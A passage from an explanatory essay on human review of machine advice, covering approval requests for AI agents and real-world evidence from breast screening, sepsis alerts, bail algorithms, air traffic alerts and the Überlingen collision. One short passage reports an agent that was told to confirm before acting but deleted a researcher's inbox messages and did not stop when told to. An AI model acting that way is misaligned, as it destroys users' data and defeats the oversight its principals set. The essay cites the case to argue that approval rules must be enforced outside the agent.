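| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
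| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information may also have helped, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure.

People also took twice as long to judge the clearest request as the short description, and they refused more safe actions. If these rates held for 1,000 requests of which only 1% were unsafe, using the clearest request would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also lead to 58 more needless refusals and nearly five more hours of work. It would be worthwhile only if stopping one unsafe action justified about 19 needless refusals and an hour and a half of someone's time.

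### Choosing which actions need approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything that crosses a boundary set by the user. This advice mostly agrees with the rule for requesting a review. High stakes and irreversibility increase the possible harm, and unusual behaviour suggests harm is more likely. A user's boundary can reflect harms the designer doesn't know about.

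But those four categories don't cover whether the reviewer can recognise a harmful action or how many other requests they have to judge. An organisation could test how well reviewers spot harmful actions under their normal workload by adding harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, the organisation needs clearer requests, fewer requests or a different safeguard. Where the law requires a person's approval, the organisation may not be able to reduce the number of requests.

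Other common advice is to combine approval at important points with live monitoring and later review in batches, and to relax approval as an agent proves reliable. Proving reliability can take a long time when the potential harm is large. In the plant, examining an irreversible change is worthwhile unless the chance of harm is below about 0.66%. To be 95% confident that the chance is that low, the operator would need to see about 450 harmless changes in a row. Those changes would also have to resemble the ones the agent will make without approval, since a good record on routine settings is weak evidence that the agent can safely vent a tank.

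Finally, software outside the agent has to enforce the approval rule. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

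## What has happened where doctors, judges and air traffic controllers receive machine advice?

Researchers can score every decision in a laboratory experiment against a known answer, but they often can't do this in hospitals, courts and control centres, because the decision changes or hides the outcome. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, or whether two aircraft would have collided if a controller hadn't turned them away from each other. The conclusions of studies of real decisions therefore depend on how researchers deal with these missing outcomes.

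| Setting | Machine's output | Who decides | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A risk category and help in spotting cancers | Radiologists | Later treatment of a cancer | Anxiety and needless procedures |
| Sepsis in hospital | An alert | Doctors and nurses | Later treatment of a life-threatening condition | Interruptions and needless tests |
| Bail | Risk scores and a recommendation | A judge | A missed court date or a new crime | Bail or jail for someone who would have caused no trouble |
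| Air traffic control | An alert that two aircraft may come too close | A controller | A possible collision | Distraction or a needless change of course |
| Cockpit | An instruction to climb or descend | A pilot | A possible collision | A needless manoeuvre |

### Breast screening with AI

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that these programmes are short of radiologists, so they have to weigh the readers' time against misses and false alarms.

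*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and also supported the radiologists as they read. The radiologists still made the decisions, and the software mainly determined how many of them read each image.

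| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell, by 44% in interim results, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by the news service ecancer.

The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more cancers being diagnosed between screenings, which are mostly cancers that the screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

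The higher hit rate is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group. Combined with the rates above, this implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that another 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group were found between screenings. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards.

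Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Unless the difference was due to chance, most of the extra cancers found must therefore be ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden for the length of the study. Finding such a cancer early may save a life, but some would never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads only to needless treatment. The hit rate rose for invasive cancers but not for those that hadn't spread from where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Longer follow-up could show how many would have caused harm.

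False alarms are common here for the same reason as in the plant, because few of the women have cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists using AI in the first 80,000 cases recalled 2.2% of women and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 2.0% and 5.1 per 1,000 without AI. About 28% of the women recalled when radiologists used AI therefore had cancer, almost the same as the share of true alarms in the plant.

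Because the trial tested the arrangement as a whole, it can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the images and how much from helping radiologists read them. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory finding that a person and an AI working together often do worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

### Why a laboratory test gave a different answer

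In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 mammograms from past screening, half of them from women with cancer. AI support made them miss more cancers.

| | Cancers found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Reread without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Reread with AI | 75% | 14% |

Signal detection theory predicts the difference between the first two rows. When half of the cases are cancers instead of fewer than one in 100, a radiologist should act on much weaker evidence. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice moved the radiologists back towards a stricter cut-off.

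With AI, the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the AI worsened their decisions on these images. But the AI's cut-off suited a different base rate from the one in this set, so the experiment is weak evidence of the AI's effect in real screening. In the Swedish trial, the software and the radiologists both worked at the base rate of an ordinary screening programme.

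*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which Dembrower and colleagues tested another way to use the AI. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this better than the conventional approach. The AI cannot influence the radiologists' first opinions, though the radiologists and the AI may still all miss the same faint cancer.

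### Hospital alerts that doctors override

Screening software gives its output when a radiologist has to make a decision anyway, but many hospital alerts interrupt a doctor who is doing something else, such as writing a prescription. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts.

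As with approval rates for AI agents, a high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Doctors at some hospitals were therefore ignoring only useless alerts, while doctors at others were also ignoring useful ones.

Some alerts add little, including a widely used one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the paper examined, the software would have given an alert in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases.

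The sepsis alert's likelihood ratio was therefore about 2, compared with 18 for the plant's alarm. It raised the chance of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. A quick look at the patient might still be justified at 12%, but it would have been nearly as justified before the alert.

The alert's marginal value was lower still, because doctors had already noticed many of the patients it flagged. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the software and not given antibiotics in time, so even perfect use of the alert could have helped few of them. The study measured the alert's accuracy, not how doctors responded to it, so it can't show whether the alerts changed any patient's treatment.

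### The outcomes that courts never see

A judge setting bail decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, sometimes only after paying money. In many American courts, the judge first sees risk scores computed from the defendant's age and criminal record. The scores predict whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 get into trouble. Nobody knows how the other 20 would have behaved. If an algorithm would have released some of those 20, researchers can't score its decisions against the judge's. They call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

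One approach is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac that made this assumption for sentencing in Virginia. The assumption fails if judges jail people for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. The jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score, and the estimate would make the algorithm look better than it is.

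### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids that assumption by using differences between judges. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The earlier discussion of broken legs described how these judges used additional facts. The judges could overrule the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

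The court's schedule assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. But some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. If one judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would show what share of all defendants get into trouble when released. No judge did, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's rate of trouble among released defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated from the line that 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble if released.

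They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score. The results show what would have happened if the algorithm had released only defendants below that score, including those a judge had jailed.

Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill from values. A judge who considers jailing a harmless person especially bad will set a higher threshold for jailing and release more people. If the judge and the algorithm differ only in that threshold, they will do equally well at the same release rate. Their results will differ only if they rank defendants differently.

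By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of trouble among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Among the people the judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among those they jailed. That figure is rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would shift it by about six points, but it suggests that the judges weren't jailing the riskiest people. Money bail may be part of the reason, since it keeps people in jail when they can't pay, regardless of their risk.

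Without random assignment of cases, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A more cautious version of the analysis extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. In that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the study is better evidence that about six judges beat the algorithm than of which six did.

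### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records, but they chose different cases. Guo and colleagues call this difference discrimination loss in their laboratory studies. Telling all the judges to follow the algorithm more often would have helped most of them but wasted the knowledge of the few who overruled it well.

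Experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The weaker judges were also swayed more by unrelated events. After a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

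A judge might do badly on this measure because they care more about something else, such as preventing violence, than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each kind of trouble and for a measure that weighted offences by their cost to society. The results were similar, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm on the weighted measure. The law in this city also allows judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The same method would be less convincing for sentencing, where a judge may also weigh punishment and deterrence.

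### A randomised trial of risk scores

The city's judges always saw the algorithm's output, so that study can't show how they would have done without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the output of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases, to compare decisions made with and without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The tool recommended either release without payment or cash bail.

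Random assignment solves the problem of unseen outcomes in a different way. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, with the following made-up results.

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment | 750 | 740 |
| Of these, arrested again | 150 | 145 |
| Of these, not arrested again | 600 | 595 |

The tool leads to five fewer misses, which are easy to count. Needless bail is harder to count because nobody can see which people would have stayed out of trouble without it. But random assignment means that both halves contain about the same number of such people, so if five fewer of them went free without payment, five more must have received needless bail. The tool has therefore prevented five errors and caused five others. This comparison shows the difference in errors between the halves, though the total in each remains unknown.

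This reasoning assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. It also assumes that seeing the tool's scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge handles the others.

In the real data, the tool made no significant difference to the judge's errors of either kind. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the rates of agreement. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge didn't. The judge would therefore have agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them, and showing them changed, on balance, only about one in five of the decisions that would have gone against them.

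No group of defendants had their bail set by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only the best and worst possible results for how it would compare with the judge. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly better for anyone who considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Such a person would want bail only when the chance of a new arrest is above 64%. At ratios below 1.78, the data couldn't show which was better.

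### Do the two bail studies disagree?

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm does worse than a judge. These findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the Dane County tool's actual recommendations, which were stricter. The tool recommended bail in about 37% of cases, while the judge without it imposed bail in 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by comparing everyone at the same release rate. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations because its threshold is too strict.

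The algorithms also differed. The city had built its own from local cases and updated it several times. In Dane County, people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

Griffin and colleagues report in the trial's final results that the tool changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% went free without payment when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without it, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities either.

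They suggest that bail may have had little effect. By their estimate, only about 5% of people would get into trouble without bail but not with it, and the rest would behave the same either way. If so, even Howard's clairvoyant could have helped judges use bail to prevent trouble in at most one case in 20, though a perfect forecast could still have spared harmless people from bail.

### Blame and recommendations

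McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that people will follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found evidence consistent with this by comparing bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, separately from the effect of the prediction itself.

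Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. The rate of misconduct among released defendants hardly changed. A visible mistake would have harmed the judges more in those few weeks, though their evidence was presumably no better than usual.

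Overall, judges rely on algorithms less than laboratory work on automation bias might suggest. *Man and machine* finds no sign that they use risk scores as a substitute for thinking, and reports that the scores' influence in Virginia fell over time. These findings are closer to those of the radiology experiment than to those of the flight simulations, perhaps because judges, like the radiologists, already have the case in front of them when they receive the advice.

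### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers who manage aircraft between airports keep the planes a minimum distance apart. Software follows the same radar tracks and gives a *conflict alert* when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts were unnecessary, based partly on how long each lasted and whether the controller responded.

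The cry-wolf effect should make controllers slow to respond to such alerts, just as the student pilots studied by Wickens and Colcombe complied less when more of their alerts were false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect among working controllers, using radar data around 495 actual alerts. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

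Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. These controllers didn't respond more slowly either. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five centres and reports that more false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close.

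Decision theory can explain why controllers didn't behave like the student pilots. About half of the alerts were true, a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, and the controller was already watching the screen, so checking took little effort. Under those conditions, ignoring true alerts would have been a serious mistake. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues also found a much weaker cry-wolf effect when people could check an alarm.

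The controllers also had good evidence of their own. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, in which case the alert added nothing. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, describe some controllers who acted without waiting for an alert and others who saw one but waited for more information. A late response can therefore reflect a sensible decision to wait for another reading rather than distrust of the alert.

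When a conflict was hard to picture, controllers were more likely to wait for the alert before acting, but less likely to respond once it sounded. This only partly fits the theory, because an ideal controller with weaker evidence of their own would have relied on the machine more both before and after the alert.

The study was observational, so centres with more false alerts may have differed in other ways, such as having more experienced staff. The unseen-outcomes problem also applies here. If a controller turns one of two aircraft after an alert and they pass safely, a researcher has to estimate where they would have gone without the turn to decide whether the alert was true.

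Controllers might respond differently if nearly all alerts were false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African system were false. Checking every alert would still be worthwhile if missing a conflict were more than about 160 times as bad as making a check, which it surely is. But people who have seen 150 false alerts in a row may not keep checking, and controllers at the American centres never faced that situation.

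### The Überlingen collision

Pilots also receive instructions from their collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Before the Überlingen collision on the night of 1 July 2002, TCAS and a controller gave contradictory instructions. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's display.

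The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, and all 71 people on board died. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew therefore had no clear instruction about which advice took priority.

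The Tupolev's crew needed to consider what the Boeing would do, as well as how reliable each source of advice was, because the danger was that both aircraft would climb or both would descend. The two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate by radio, so an instruction to climb also means that the other aircraft has been told to descend. The Tupolev's crew should therefore have climbed if they thought the Boeing was more likely to descend than to climb, which it was if its crew obeyed TCAS.

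Each crew's best action depends on what it expects the other crew to do. If pilots sometimes obey TCAS and sometimes the controller, neither crew can predict the other's actions. A common rule makes each crew more predictable, which gives the other a stronger reason to follow the rule.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the traffic conflict is over.

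This is close to preemption, in which an authority's advice replaces a person's own reasons. The usual case for combining advice with one's own reasons is weaker here, because a pilot who departs from the instruction, even for a good reason, makes the other crew's instruction less safe. The rule can't guarantee that both crews will comply, so ACAS X allows for pilots who respond late or not at all.
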